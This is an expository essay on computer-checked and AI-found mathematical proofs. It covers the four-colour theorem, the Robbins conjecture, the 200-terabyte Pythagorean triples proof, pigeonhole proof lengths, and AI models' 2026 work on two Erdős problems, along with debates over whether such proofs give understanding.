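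The result is partly a proof by exhaustion and partly a proof by an idea. The total of 12 explains why every map has places where countries have few neighbours, and Kempe's swaps explain how to recolour around such a place. But the proof doesn't explain why there should be an unavoidable list made up entirely of reducible configurations. Appel and Haken chose promising candidates by avoiding three features that Heesch had noticed. Nobody had managed to reduce a configuration with any of these features, but nobody had proved it impossible either.

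### What later proofs removed from the doubt

The journal's referees checked the discharging from Appel and Haken's notes and the reducibility with a separate program. Ulrich Schmidt, in Aachen, later found an error in the discharging procedure, and Appel and Haken published a corrected version in 1989. In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1994) gave two reasons why some doubt remained. The first was that nobody could verify the computer's part by hand. The second, which they found more disturbing, was that as far as they knew nobody had independently checked all of the part that people were supposed to verify. They tried to read the proof themselves but soon gave up, partly because they would have had to type in descriptions of some 1,400 configurations.

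Robertson and colleagues published their own proof in 1997, using the same general method. It has 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, compared with more than 300 rules in Appel and Haken's proof. A person can check that the list of configurations is unavoidable in a few months, and a computer can do so in a few minutes because this part is written in a form that a program can read. Checking that the configurations are reducible still requires a computer. The new proof removed most of the worry about the long hand-written argument, but readers still had to trust the programs.

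Gonthier pointed out in *Formal Proof* that running the same program again gives little reassurance that it is correct, since a programmer's mistake will produce the same wrong answer each time. In 2000 his group set out to prove part of the 1997 code correct. They succeeded, but then had to check whether they had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. The only way to check was to formalise the entire theorem, which they did in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq.

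Gonthier wrote a checking program inside Coq and proved once that whenever it returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq can then run the program on each of the 633 configurations and accept the results as proofs, so the formal proof does not spell out the 20 million cases for each of the largest configurations. This turned out to be the easiest part and took a few months of part-time work. The basic theory of maps, which written proofs often support with pictures, took a few years.

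Someone who doubts the theorem no longer has to read the argument or the code, but still has to trust Coq and check that the formal statement means what it should. Gonthier made the check manageable. The final statement depends on about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines about real numbers, whereas an earlier version depended on 5,000 lines of difficult definitions.

Gonthier also reports that formalising the proof produced new mathematics, including what seems to be a new definition of a planar map, and calls formal proof a tool that "compels us to understand why a proof works". It does make us understand how the parts of the argument depend on one another. But the formal proof relies on the same 633 configurations, and we still don't know why such a list exists. Thomas, a co-author of the 1997 proof, later wrote in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not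 yet fully understood".

Later proofs use more configurations. Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) uses 2,822, because with a longer list Kempe's swaps alone can reduce every one. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, use more than 8,200. They prove that the number of separate places where we can reduce a map grows in proportion to its size, whereas earlier proofs guaranteed only one such place. Their main insight is that reducible configurations also occur in large "flat" regions, where the charge after discharging is zero everywhere. A program can therefore colour maps much faster by reducing many places at once.

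No reader needs to look at the 8,200 configurations, but Inoue and colleagues intend people to read and understand the rest of the proof, including the algorithms. They have not produced a formal proof, partly because the computation is much larger than the one in Gonthier's formal proof of 2005. Readers therefore have to trust ordinary C++ programs again, but they learn something about maps that Gonthier's proof does not contain.

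### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer proof had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. They had expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a competent reader could go through the whole argument and be convinced by it. Nobody can do this with the reducibility calculations, so anyone who accepts them must believe that carefully written programs reliably give true answers. That is a claim about equipment, and only experience supports it, so Tymoczko concluded that our knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical, like knowledge in the natural sciences. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his remark that accepting the theorem means "changing the sense of the underlying concept of 'proof.'"

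Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that there was nothing philosophically new here, because mathematics had in some sense always been empirical. Anyone who does a long calculation on paper also relies on past experience of getting such calculations right. Appel and Haken doubted that checking by hand would find every error in a long, highly computational proof, and thought that checking programs was probably more efficient for routine calculations.

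Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that the program's output can give us a priori knowledge, or knowledge whose justification doesn't depend on experience. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) finds this view more attractive than Tymoczko's or Detlefsen and Luker's. Burge's argument is roughly that we need our eyes to read a computer's output just as we need them to read a proof in a book, and we don't usually count eyesight among the reasons for believing a theorem. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone reading the output learns only that the check succeeded and can't follow the reasons as a reader of the book can.

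Another reply is that Tymoczko confused whether an argument is a proof, which depends on whether its steps follow, with whether anyone can survey it, which depends on human abilities. On this view, the concept of proof has not changed, and this proof is simply too long to read. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly observes that a human could in principle do the same task as such programs, given enough time.

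This seems the best answer to the claim about the concept of proof, especially now that Gonthier's version specifies every step. But it does little to weaken Tymoczko's claim about our knowledge. Gonthier says we can establish the reliability of the checking software empirically, because it runs on many different inputs. Trusting that software is much safer than trusting a program written for a single theorem, but it still requires an assumption about equipment.

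The whole dispute is about how we know that the theorem is true. Even if Burge is right that our knowledge is a priori, that doesn't tell a mathematician why four colours are enough. The Robbins conjecture, which a computer proved twenty years later, shows that even a proof short enough to survey need not provide that understanding.

### The Robbins conjecture

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that all its laws follow from three equations. Writing x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x", two of the equations say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x. Shortly afterwards Herbert Robbins proposed replacing it with an equation that has one n fewer:

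n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

This is easy to confirm in ordinary logic, where the left-hand side means that "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true, which happens exactly when x is true. Mathematicians call anything that obeys the new equation and the two laws about sums a Robbins algebra. Robbins conjectured that every Robbins algebra also obeys all the other laws of Boolean algebra, which is harder to confirm.

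Neither Robbins nor Huntington could prove this, and the logician Alfred Tarski made the problem widely known. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts that researchers on automated proof at Argonne National Laboratory worked on it from the late 1970s. Steve Winker showed that it would be enough to prove that every Robbins algebra has two elements c and d with c + d = c, so that d behaves like "false" at least when added to c. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found expressions for such a pair after searching for about eight days. Its proof had 17 steps, and McCune later reduced it to eight.

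Anyone who knows school algebra can check steps of this kind. For example, we may replace x in Robbins's equation with n(u + v), and y with n(u + n(v)). The first part of the left-hand side then becomes n(n(u + v) + n(u + n(v))), which the original equation says is just u. The result is

n(u + n(n(u + v) + n(n(u + n(v))))) = n(u + v)

This new equation is correct, but it is hard to say what it means or why anyone would want it. A proof-search program produces thousands of such equations and keeps combining them until it reaches the goal. The finished proof contains only the few that were needed. A reader can check each one but cannot guess the next, and would struggle to reconstruct the proof a week later.

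People also had little intuition about the problem. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) notes that every known example of a Robbins algebra was Boolean. With the theorem about six people, we can look at a group of five and see how the theorem fails. Here there was no exception to study, and McCune's result means that none exists. The proof method was not meant for human readers either. Alan Robinson, whose resolution rule of the 1960s underlies many automated provers, described it as "machine-oriented, rather than human-oriented", and later regretted that it might have helped to drive mathematicians and automated reasoning apart.

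Several people tried to make the proof easier to follow. *Studying Algebraic Structures using Prover9 and Mace4* (2019) cites an "anthropomorphized version" that Stanley Burris wrote in about 1997 and a revision that Bernd Dahn published in 1998. Dahn reworked EQP's proof by hand. Such a revision can group steps and name recurring expressions, which helps a reader follow the argument, but it may still not explain why Robbins's equation was strong enough.

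Some specialists would reject this low opinion of the proof. *A Spectrum of Applications of Automated Reasoning* holds that proofs from axioms are more likely than other kinds to provide new insights, and that people can learn from them. Such proofs show exactly which assumptions a result needs, and someone who studies many of them may pick up useful techniques. Others can also build on the theorem without understanding its proof. For instance, *Linear groupoids and the associated wreath products* shows that Robbins's equation and just one other, (x + y) + z = y + (z + x), are enough to give all of Boolean algebra, a result that also rests on a proof found by a computer.

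### Twenty-two million small problems

In September 2024 Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, which produced many problems like Robbins's, all about magmas. A magma is a set with one operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into a third and need not obey any rules. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. For every pair of laws, the project's members asked whether each magma that obeys one must obey the other. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that by April 2025 they had answered all 22,028,942 questions and checked the answers in Lean.

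About 37% of the implications are true. Most of those follow from others, so only 10,657 needed a direct proof, and automated provers could supply these very quickly. Some of the proofs, like EQP's, were hard for people to read. For example, the law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z) holds only in a magma with a single element, and every known proof of this had come from a computer. Members of the project rewrote one so that people could read it.

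Tao issued a public challenge about another case. The prover Vampire had shown in 62 steps that the law

x = x ◇ (y ◇ ((z ◇ x) ◇ y))

implies

x = x ◇ (y ◇ (z ◇ (x ◇ z)))

but nobody could make sense of the proof, and Tao asked for a different one by any means. Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026), in *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*, suspected that many of the steps were accidents of the search. They wrote a program, Krympa, that treats each intermediate equation as a small theorem and has two provers prove it again, sometimes with the help of earlier equations and sometimes in a more general form. It then puts together the shortest combination it can find. The new proof has 20 steps.

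Krympa also shortened proofs for other problems from the project. Among 117 proofs with at least 15 steps, it reduced the average length from 26.3 steps to 11.4, and it cut one proof from 151 steps to 10. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025), thinking mainly of proofs by language models, worry that machine proofs may be almost impossible to compress. But at least for these equations, much of the length came from the prover and not from the theorem. Kondylidou and colleagues did not test whether readers understood the shorter proofs better.

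The end of the 20-step proof contains something more useful than its length suggests. By that point, Krympa has found an element T for which two equations hold, whatever x and w are:

x ◇ (T ◇ x) = x

x ◇ (T ◇ x) = (x ◇ (T ◇ x)) ◇ (w ◇ (T ◇ w))

If we use the first equation to simplify the second, we get x = x ◇ w. Krympa's proof uses this only when w is y ◇ (z ◇ (x ◇ z)), because that gives the law Tao asked about. But w can be anything, so the original law holds only if the operation always returns its first input. This makes Tao's implication obvious, along with every other law that says x equals x combined with something.

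Michael Kinyon's answer to the challenge, found with Prover9, proves this general fact directly. It takes 24 steps, four more than Krympa's proof, but it explains much better why the implication holds. We might still ask why the original law allows no other operation, and the answer is again a series of substitutions.

Length and lack of explanation are therefore separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. After Gonthier's work, anyone who only wants to know that the four-colour theorem is true need not worry about the proof's length, but he did not find a reason for the list of configurations. Inoue and colleagues made the list about thirteen times as long as the one from 1997 and explained more about maps. EQP's proof was short from the start, but its readers still needed an idea that explained it, and checking or shortening the proof might not have supplied one.

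## The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples

The proof of the Robbins conjecture is short enough to check by hand. Twenty years later, three computer scientists produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. It concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The question is whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. If we colour the odd numbers red and the even numbers blue, no triple is all red, because two odd squares add up to an even number. But some triples, such as 6, 8 and 10, are all blue.

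Ronald Graham, a leading figure in Ramsey theory, offered $100 for an answer. By 2015 Joshua Cooper and Ralph Overstreet had found a colouring that works for the numbers up to 7,664, and according to *The Science of Brute Force* there had been a conjecture that a valid colouring exists however far the numbers go. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the numbers up to 7,824 have a valid colouring and the numbers up to 7,825 have none. A computer can check the colouring for 7,824 in a second. Proving that none exists for 7,825 means ruling out 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

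### From squares to yes-or-no constraints

Each number gets a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple then gives two constraints. For 3, 4 and 5 they are

x₃ or x₄ or x₅

(not x₃) or (not x₄) or (not x₅)

Up to 7,825 there are 9,472 Pythagorean triples, which involve 6,494 different numbers. Each triple gives two constraints, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue number. The program that writes out all the constraints is 19 lines long, so a person can check it.

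We can drop some triples. The number 3 belongs to no triple except 3, 4, 5, so we can colour everything else first and then choose a colour for 3 that keeps this triple mixed. Removing this triple may leave another number in only one triple, which we can then drop in the same way. Repeating this step leaves 7,336 triples and 3,745 numbers.

Swapping red and blue turns any valid colouring into another, so we can also assume that one particular number is red. Heule and colleagues chose 2,520, which occurs in more triples than any other number. This symmetry halves the work, but it is the only one the problem has, whereas with the six acquaintances we could also exchange the people.

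### A million cases

An ordinary solver works well when a short chain of reasoning leads to a contradiction, but this problem had no such chain at the start. Heule and colleagues therefore used cube-and-conquer, in which one program splits the problem into cases until each is easy enough for a second program to refute.

The first program chooses where to split by trying both colours for a number. If 2,520 is red, for example, then the other two numbers in each of its triples cannot both be red. A constraint on two numbers is more useful than one on three, because colouring either number may force the colour of the other. The program favours numbers for which both colours create many such constraints, and it gives more weight to constraints that are likely to force a colour. It produced a million cases, some fixed by 12 choices of colour and others by as many as 49. It then divided each of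 these, producing billions of smaller cases.

The rule for choosing numbers contains three constants, which the researchers tuned by hand. They had expected to need about 300,000 processor hours with the standard settings, but the tuned version took 35,000, or about two days on 800 processors. Human ingenuity made the proof possible by improving the search, without requiring any new discovery about squares.

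### Checking 200 terabytes

The certificate must show that dropping triples and fixing the colour of 2,520 do not affect the result, that each of the million cases is impossible, and that the cases cover every possibility. Checking it took about 16,000 processor hours. Compression reduced it only to 14 terabytes, so Heule and colleagues published the 68-gigabyte list of cases instead. A solver can use this list to regenerate the certificate in about 13,000 processor hours.

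Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp repeated the work with a checker they had proved correct in Coq. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that they solved the cases again, converted the resulting 175 terabytes into a more detailed format of 389 terabytes, and checked all of it in 2,608 processor days. Few written proofs are checked this thoroughly. But in August 2026 Szeider found that the link to the 68-gigabyte archive no longer worked, so anyone who now doubts the proof may have to start by repeating the search.

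Certificates matter because a plain exhaustive search produces no comparable record for others to check. *Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems* (2026) compares such a search with a certificate-producing solver on a question about placing points in a cube so that no three lie on a line. The search would have taken an estimated 88 days on one processor core, and readers would have had to trust the paper's own code to have missed no case. The solver took minutes, and other people can check its certificate.

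### Why the colourings stop at 7,825

Heule and colleagues did find part of a reason. Once 2,520 is red, 2,304 of the numbers up to 7,824 have the same colour in every valid colouring. In particular, 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, and 625 and 7,800 are always blue. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825²

625² + 7,800² = 7,825²

The first equation rules out red for 7,825 and the second rules out blue.

This two-line argument covers more than 10⁴⁷¹ valid colourings, because the colours of 1,567 numbers make no difference in one of the solutions for 7,824. The same four numbers prevent us from extending any of these colourings. Lange might count this as an explanation, because it traces one shared feature of the colourings to another. But a reader will then ask why those four numbers always have those colours, and the only known answer is the search.

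Nothing about 7,825 itself seems to help explain why the colouring fails there. The blog post *How hard really is SAT* (2016) lists seven triples in which it is the largest number, but 5,525 is the largest in 22, and the numbers up to 5,525 can still be coloured without a single-coloured triple. The post suggests thinking of 7,825 as a tipping point.

We might hope for a better answer to the less exact question of why the colourings have to stop at all. In 2017 Heule and Kullmann knew of no ordinary proof that they do. *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Leng, 2026) gives a different proof. Leng supposes that someone has coloured all the whole numbers so that no triple is all one colour, and derives a contradiction using ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems that follow a fixed rule. The theorem doesn't mention any particular number,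 so we still rely on the computation to know that the limit is 7,825.

*Pythagorean triples in level sets of completely multiplicative functions* (2026) notes that even the less exact question is open for three colours. Heule and Kullmann found a valid three-colouring of the numbers up to ten million. Mathematicians have proved that, however many colours we use, some triple has two shorter sides of the same colour, and another has a shorter side of the same colour as its longest side. But *Recurrence for pretentious systems along generalized Pythagorean triples* (2025) explains that the techniques behind these results do not extend from pairs to all three numbers.

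### Truths that may have no short reason

Heule and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether their theorem could have a proof that people can read, or whether the gigantic list of cases "is the best there is". A year later, Heule and Kullmann introduced the word "alien" for a short, provable statement that has only very long proofs. They did not count the four-colour theorem as alien, because people understand how its proof divides the problem into cases. They thought the exact limit of 7,825 was probably alien, even if someone found a short proof that a limit exists.

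The Erdős discrepancy problem had already followed this course. Erdős conjectured that in any endless sequence of +1s and −1s, we can choose d and a stopping point so that adding up every d-th term from the start gives a total as far from zero as we like. A solver settled the first open case by showing that no sequence of 1,161 terms keeps every such total between −2 and 2. The certificate took up about a gigabyte. Terence Tao later proved the whole conjecture with a conceptual argument, but the figure of 1,161 still depends on the solver.

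Heule and Kullmann defend brute force partly by arguing that ignoring alien statements would leave random holes in our knowledge. Mathematicians already value results about the limits of proof, such as the discovery that the usual axioms cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. It is also interesting in itself to ask why the colouring problem is easy for a + b = c but so hard for a² + b² = c². The defence does not depend on admiring long proofs, and in a talk called *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, Heule said that the size of this one was unimportant and that a shorter proof would have been preferable.

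Heule and Kullmann also raise a more radical possibility. Perhaps for every number of colours, no valid colouring exists beyond some point, but each case needs its own gigantic proof, and these proofs grow so quickly that no single proof covers them all. The general statement would then be true but unprovable from the usual axioms.

This is speculation, as they acknowledge. Kurt Gödel's methods can produce artificial statements that are short but have only very long proofs, but nobody has shown that the theorem about 7,825 is one of them. That would require ruling out every short proof, including proofs that use ideas nobody has had yet. The length of the known proof is weak evidence that no short one exists, because solvers also produce very long proofs of facts that are true for an obvious reason.

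### Pigeons and new definitions

Ten pigeons cannot occupy nine holes with at most one per hole, because there are more pigeons than holes. Hardly anyone would ask for a longer explanation of this case of the pigeonhole principle, but when Szeider gave the problem to a solver, the certificate took up 63.4 megabytes.

Solvers reason mostly by resolution, whose only rule is that "x or P" and "not x, or Q" together imply "P or Q". We can see how this works with three pigeons, A, B and C, and two holes, where A1 means "A is in hole 1", and so on.

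1. A1 or A2 must hold, and A1 and B1 cannot both hold. So A2 holds or B1 does not.
2. B1 or B2 must hold. So A2 or B2 holds, which means that A or B is in hole 2.
3. A2 and C2 cannot both hold. So B2 holds or C2 does not.
4. B2 and C2 cannot both hold. So C2 does not hold.

Four similar steps show that C is not in hole 1 either, and two more complete the contradiction, for a total of ten.

The proof gets long very quickly as the number of pigeons grows. Each line can mention only particular pigeons in particular holes, so there is no short way to state that seven pigeons need seven holes. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of even the shortest resolution proof of the principle grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A feasibly constructive lower bound for resolution proofs*, recount how later work extended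 his method to obtain exponential bounds.

Stephen Cook had already found in 1976 that the proofs become much shorter if we may also introduce new variables as abbreviations. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, describe his definition as moving a pigeon. In the example with three pigeons, we take away pigeon C and hole 2. If A or B was in hole 2, we move it to the place that C has left. The new variables A′ and B′ record which pigeons are in hole 1 afterwards:

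A′ means A1 or (C1 and A2)

B′ means B1 or (C1 and B2)

A′ must hold. If A was not originally in hole 1, it was in hole 2, so C was in hole 1 and A has taken C's place. B′ must hold for the same reason. But if both hold, two of the original three pigeons must have shared a hole, which is not allowed.

This takes 13 lines, three more than the direct proof, so the definition doesn't shorten the proof for three pigeons. For larger numbers, Cook's method removes one pigeon and one hole at a time until the contradiction is obvious. Ten pigeons take 2,505 lines and 101 pigeons take 26,169,100. Doubling the number of holes makes the proof about 16 times as long, whereas for a resolution proof this factor keeps growing as the number of holes increases.

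Grosof and colleagues added a second definition, a variable meaning that none of three particular pigeons is in a given hole. This reduced the proof for 101 pigeons to 2,456,527 lines. They also ran two leading solvers on the problem. The solvers' proofs grew exponentially, and with more than ten holes they were far longer than Cook's.

So in this example we can measure what an idea contributes. Cook's definition lets one line cover many arrangements of pigeons that a resolution proof has to treat separately. But the measurement depends on which rules we allow. *Polynomial size proofs of the propositional pigeonhole principle* (Buss, 1987) gives reasonably short proofs in Frege systems, which are close to textbook logic. These systems can work with complicated formulas without abbreviating them, so new definitions are only one way to make the proofs short.

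A shorter proof may also be no easier to understand. Nobody would learn the pigeonhole principle from a proof of 26 million lines, or even one of two million. Each of these proofs covers only one number of pigeons, while the ordinary argument covers every number.

The comparison is more useful as a warning against reading too much into the 200 terabytes. The certificate's format allows new definitions, and Heule and colleagues note that it is about as powerful as Cook's system. The rules did not prevent a short proof, but the solvers had no good way to look for helpful definitions. Heule and colleagues wrote that, to a person, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information". The certificate for ten pigeons would probably look much the same to someone who didn't know what it was about.

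A definition like Cook's may be less likely to work for the triples. His works because the pigeons are all alike, and so are the holes. The triples have no symmetry except the exchange of colours, and Heule and Kullmann describe the problem as "random-like". If they are right, there may be no pattern for a definition to capture, at least for the exact limit.

### Searches inside a larger argument

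For the triples, people contributed little mathematics beyond the 19-line program. Several later proofs combine a search with a substantial argument. In 2024 Heule and Manfred Scheucher proved that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. This can fail for 29 points. There are infinitely many ways to place 30 points, so they had to make the problem finite before a solver could help. For every three points, they recorded only whether the path from the first to the second to the third turns clockwise or anticlockwise. These yes-or-no facts determine whether there is an empty hexagon.

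This translation is much harder to trust than the one for triples. Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, spent about 300 hours formalising it in Lean. They found and corrected a small error in one step, which assumed that x/y increases from point to point when only y/x does. They then solved all 312,418 cases again in about 25,900 processor hours and checked each certificate as the solver produced it, without storing any.

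One of them also adapted the constraints to prove a related theorem, that any 17 points include a convex hexagon, possibly with other points inside it. This person did not understand the relevant part of the proof, but was confident in the result because Lean's kernel had checked every step. This case is a small counterexample to Fukui's claim that methods spread only through minds, although the person had colleagues who understood the method.

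The 174 terabytes of certificates that Szeider streamed into Lean were for this problem, and every one passed. But an early version of the tool gave every data stream the same name, which made the axioms Lean recorded for different cases inconsistent with one another. Szeider therefore does not claim the final theorem, and fixing the error would mean solving every case again. The corrected tool has since produced complete Lean theorems for other problems. The largest is that however we colour the numbers from 1 to 312 red or blue, there must be three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones. It required 25.9 terabytes of certificates.

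A search can also support a theorem about infinitely many cases. *From the Finite to the Infinite* (2025) concerns Norin's conjecture about colouring cubes of any dimension. Zdeněk Dvořák had derived a bound for every dimension from facts about three-dimensional cubes that he checked by hand. The new work keeps the general argument and uses a solver for the finite part, which gives a better bound. A reader can follow why the small cases imply the general result, and has to take only the small cases on trust.

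Mathematical knowledge can help with the splitting too. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports that the usual cube-and-conquer method did not make problems about families of sets much easier. Dividing the problems by what their variables meant worked better. It led to a verified proof of Chvátal's conjecture, a long-standing question in this area, for sets built from eight elements, one more than the previous record.

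In other work, the search itself provided a clue to an explanation. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, studied committees whose members each rank a list of options. For every two options, a majority prefers one of them. With enough voters, every pattern of majority preferences is possible. They proved that five voters are enough for every pattern on 12 options but too few for some patterns on 22. They certified four of their negative results, taking the proof about Pythagorean triples as their standard of evidence.

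Their first impossible pattern had 23 options. A general-purpose solver had failed to settle it in six weeks, but their own program, which uses the pattern's symmetry, settled it in 22 hours on a laptop. The pattern is also balanced: every option beats exactly 11 others, and every pair of options jointly beats the same number of others. Either property might have explained why five voters could not produce it. So they tested the 36 other patterns on 23 options that are balanced in the same way, 32 of which have no symmetry at all, and five voters could not produce any of them. The searches do not show why balance would have this effect, but they do show that the explanation need not involve symmetry.

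## Two Erdős problems solved by AI with readable proofs

The certificate for the Pythagorean triples problem records the search that produced it. A language model may also try many approaches, but its final output can be a few pages of ordinary mathematics. This happened in the spring of 2026 with two of the more than 1,000 problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős collected.

### Sets in which no number divides another

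A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as with 6, 10 and 15. Erdős gave each number n above 1 a weight of 1/(n log n), where log is the natural logarithm, and studied the total weight of such sets. The primes have a total of about 1.64, and in 2022 Jared Lichtman proved that no primitive set has more. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, the total is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Lichtman had proved this with 1.399 in place of 1.

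In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which proved the conjecture. Price, Lichtman and Tao are among the eight authors of a paper on the proof, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). It explains the idea using chains, which are sequences such as 1, 2, 4, 12 where each number divides the next. A primitive set contains at most one number from any chain. Suppose we could build a random chain that passes through each n with probability at least 1/(n log n). The sum of these probabilities over a primitive set is the average number of its members on the chain, which is at most 1. So the sum of 1/(n log n) over the set would also be at most 1.

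We still need a suitable random chain. At each step down, we divide n by one of the prime powers that divide it, choosing each power of a prime p with probability log p / log n. From 12, we can divide by 2, 4 or 3, which gives 6 with probability 28%, 3 with 28% and 4 with 44%. These probabilities add up to 1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, so log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3. If we reverse the process, starting at 1 and multiplying, the chain passes through each large n with a probability very close to 1/(n log n). The small discrepancy is why the total may slightly exceed 1.

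Earlier work, beginning with a paper by Erdős in 1935, in effect always divided a number by its largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. That chain visits numbers with only small prime factors more often than necessary, and it visits some others only about 56% as often as the argument requires, so it gives a limit of 1/0.56, or about 1.78. Alexeev and colleagues also explain that this chain alone could not have given a limit of 1, because the same argument applies to a wider class of sets for which 1.78 is the correct limit.

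In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao said that the people who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". According to heise online's *Creative solution*, he thought the wrong turn was translating the problem into a continuous setting, whereas the AI runs stayed with whole numbers. Tao's blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026) adds a general theorem that whenever a limit of this kind holds, some random chain proves it. So if the conjecture was true, a suitable chain had to exist, and the insight was finding one simple enough to calculate with.

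### Points one unit apart

The other problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives nearly 2n. In 1946 Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Each grid point has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². If we shrink the grid by a factor of 5, every point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1. Shrinking it by a factor of 65, which is 5 × 13, gives 36 instead. Multiplying the factor by another prime of the right kind triples the number again, but each such prime is larger than the last and requires a larger grid, so the gain is slight.

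Erdős conjectured that nothing does much better: for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The best proved upper bound, n^(4/3), dates from 1984. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

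1. Treat the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1. Two points that differ by this number are one unit apart, so we want a number system with many numbers of length 1.
2. Erdős's method amounts to using more and more primes in one system. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the system. Among the numbers a + bi, 101 has two prime factors, 10 + i and 10 − i. If we also allow the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33, it has 64 factors in 32 pairs. (Strictly speaking, the factors are sets of numbers called ideals.) Each pair offers a choice, so the supply of numbers of length 1 can grow exponentially with f, the number of pairs.
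3. Larger systems have a cost, because their numbers may be spread so thinly that the gain disappears. Work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s provides an endless tower of larger systems in which the cost per pair stays below a fixed limit and 101 keeps splitting completely. Using high powers of 101 gives enough choices per pair to exceed that limit.
4. Each number in such a system has f complex coordinates, and a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. We collect numbers whose coordinates all lie within a fixed radius and plot only one coordinate of each. This gives at most B^f points. If we count each pair once from either end, there are at least A^f unit distances, where A is greater than B and neither depends on f. The exponent is then at least log A / log B, which stays above 1 however large f becomes.

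With the primes used above, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture. The model had not calculated a value for the exponent. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) obtained 1.014. *The 80-Year-Old Math Problem an AI Just Broke, Explained* reports a later improvement to 1.0318 and an upper limit of about 1.2143 for this method.

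### Why nobody had found the counterexample

Most people who worked on the unit distance problem were trying to prove Erdős's conjecture. Timothy Gowers writes in the *Remarks* that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. A 2025 theorem, which Morrison mentions in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, also gave evidence for the conjecture by showing that a similar limit holds for typical alternative ways of measuring distance.

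Will Sawin explains why even someone looking for a counterexample would probably have given up. The natural approach is to choose one larger number system and take bigger and bigger sets of points from it. Whichever system we choose, this only reproduces Erdős's 1946 result, so there is no apparent reason to think the choice matters or to try a whole sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using many systems of limited size. He thought of letting the size increase but found it a "very scary dynamic", with too many quantities to track and no guiding intuition.

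Thomas Bloom says that to succeed, a person would have needed time to spend on the problem, a serious wish to disprove it, faith in other number systems, and enough class field theory to recognise that the right systems exist. Few people who knew the geometry also knew that theory. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who wrote the *Remarks* would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together a month earlier to look for one. Nobody can test this, and as Wood says, there was no particular reason to assemble such a group.

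### Whether the ideas were new

Both proofs relied on old ideas. The rule for the random chain uses a standard identity from number theory, and combinatorialists had long used random chains to bound the size of families of sets. Mathematicians had already used Golod–Shafarevich towers in coding theory and sphere packing. The trick of comparing factors to produce special numbers resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose.

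The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* concludes that the model's crucial contribution was to assume that Erdős was wrong and to keep applying known approaches. This seems to slightly understate what is new in the proof. Alon and colleagues identify one new ingredient, letting the size of the number system grow without limit when counting numbers of length 1. Arul Shankar, one of those colleagues, credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". Similarly, nobody had explicitly used a random chain in the way the primitive sets proof does, although earlier arguments contained one implicitly. In both cases the model applied known tools to a problem where people had not tried them, which is also how mathematicians often make progress.

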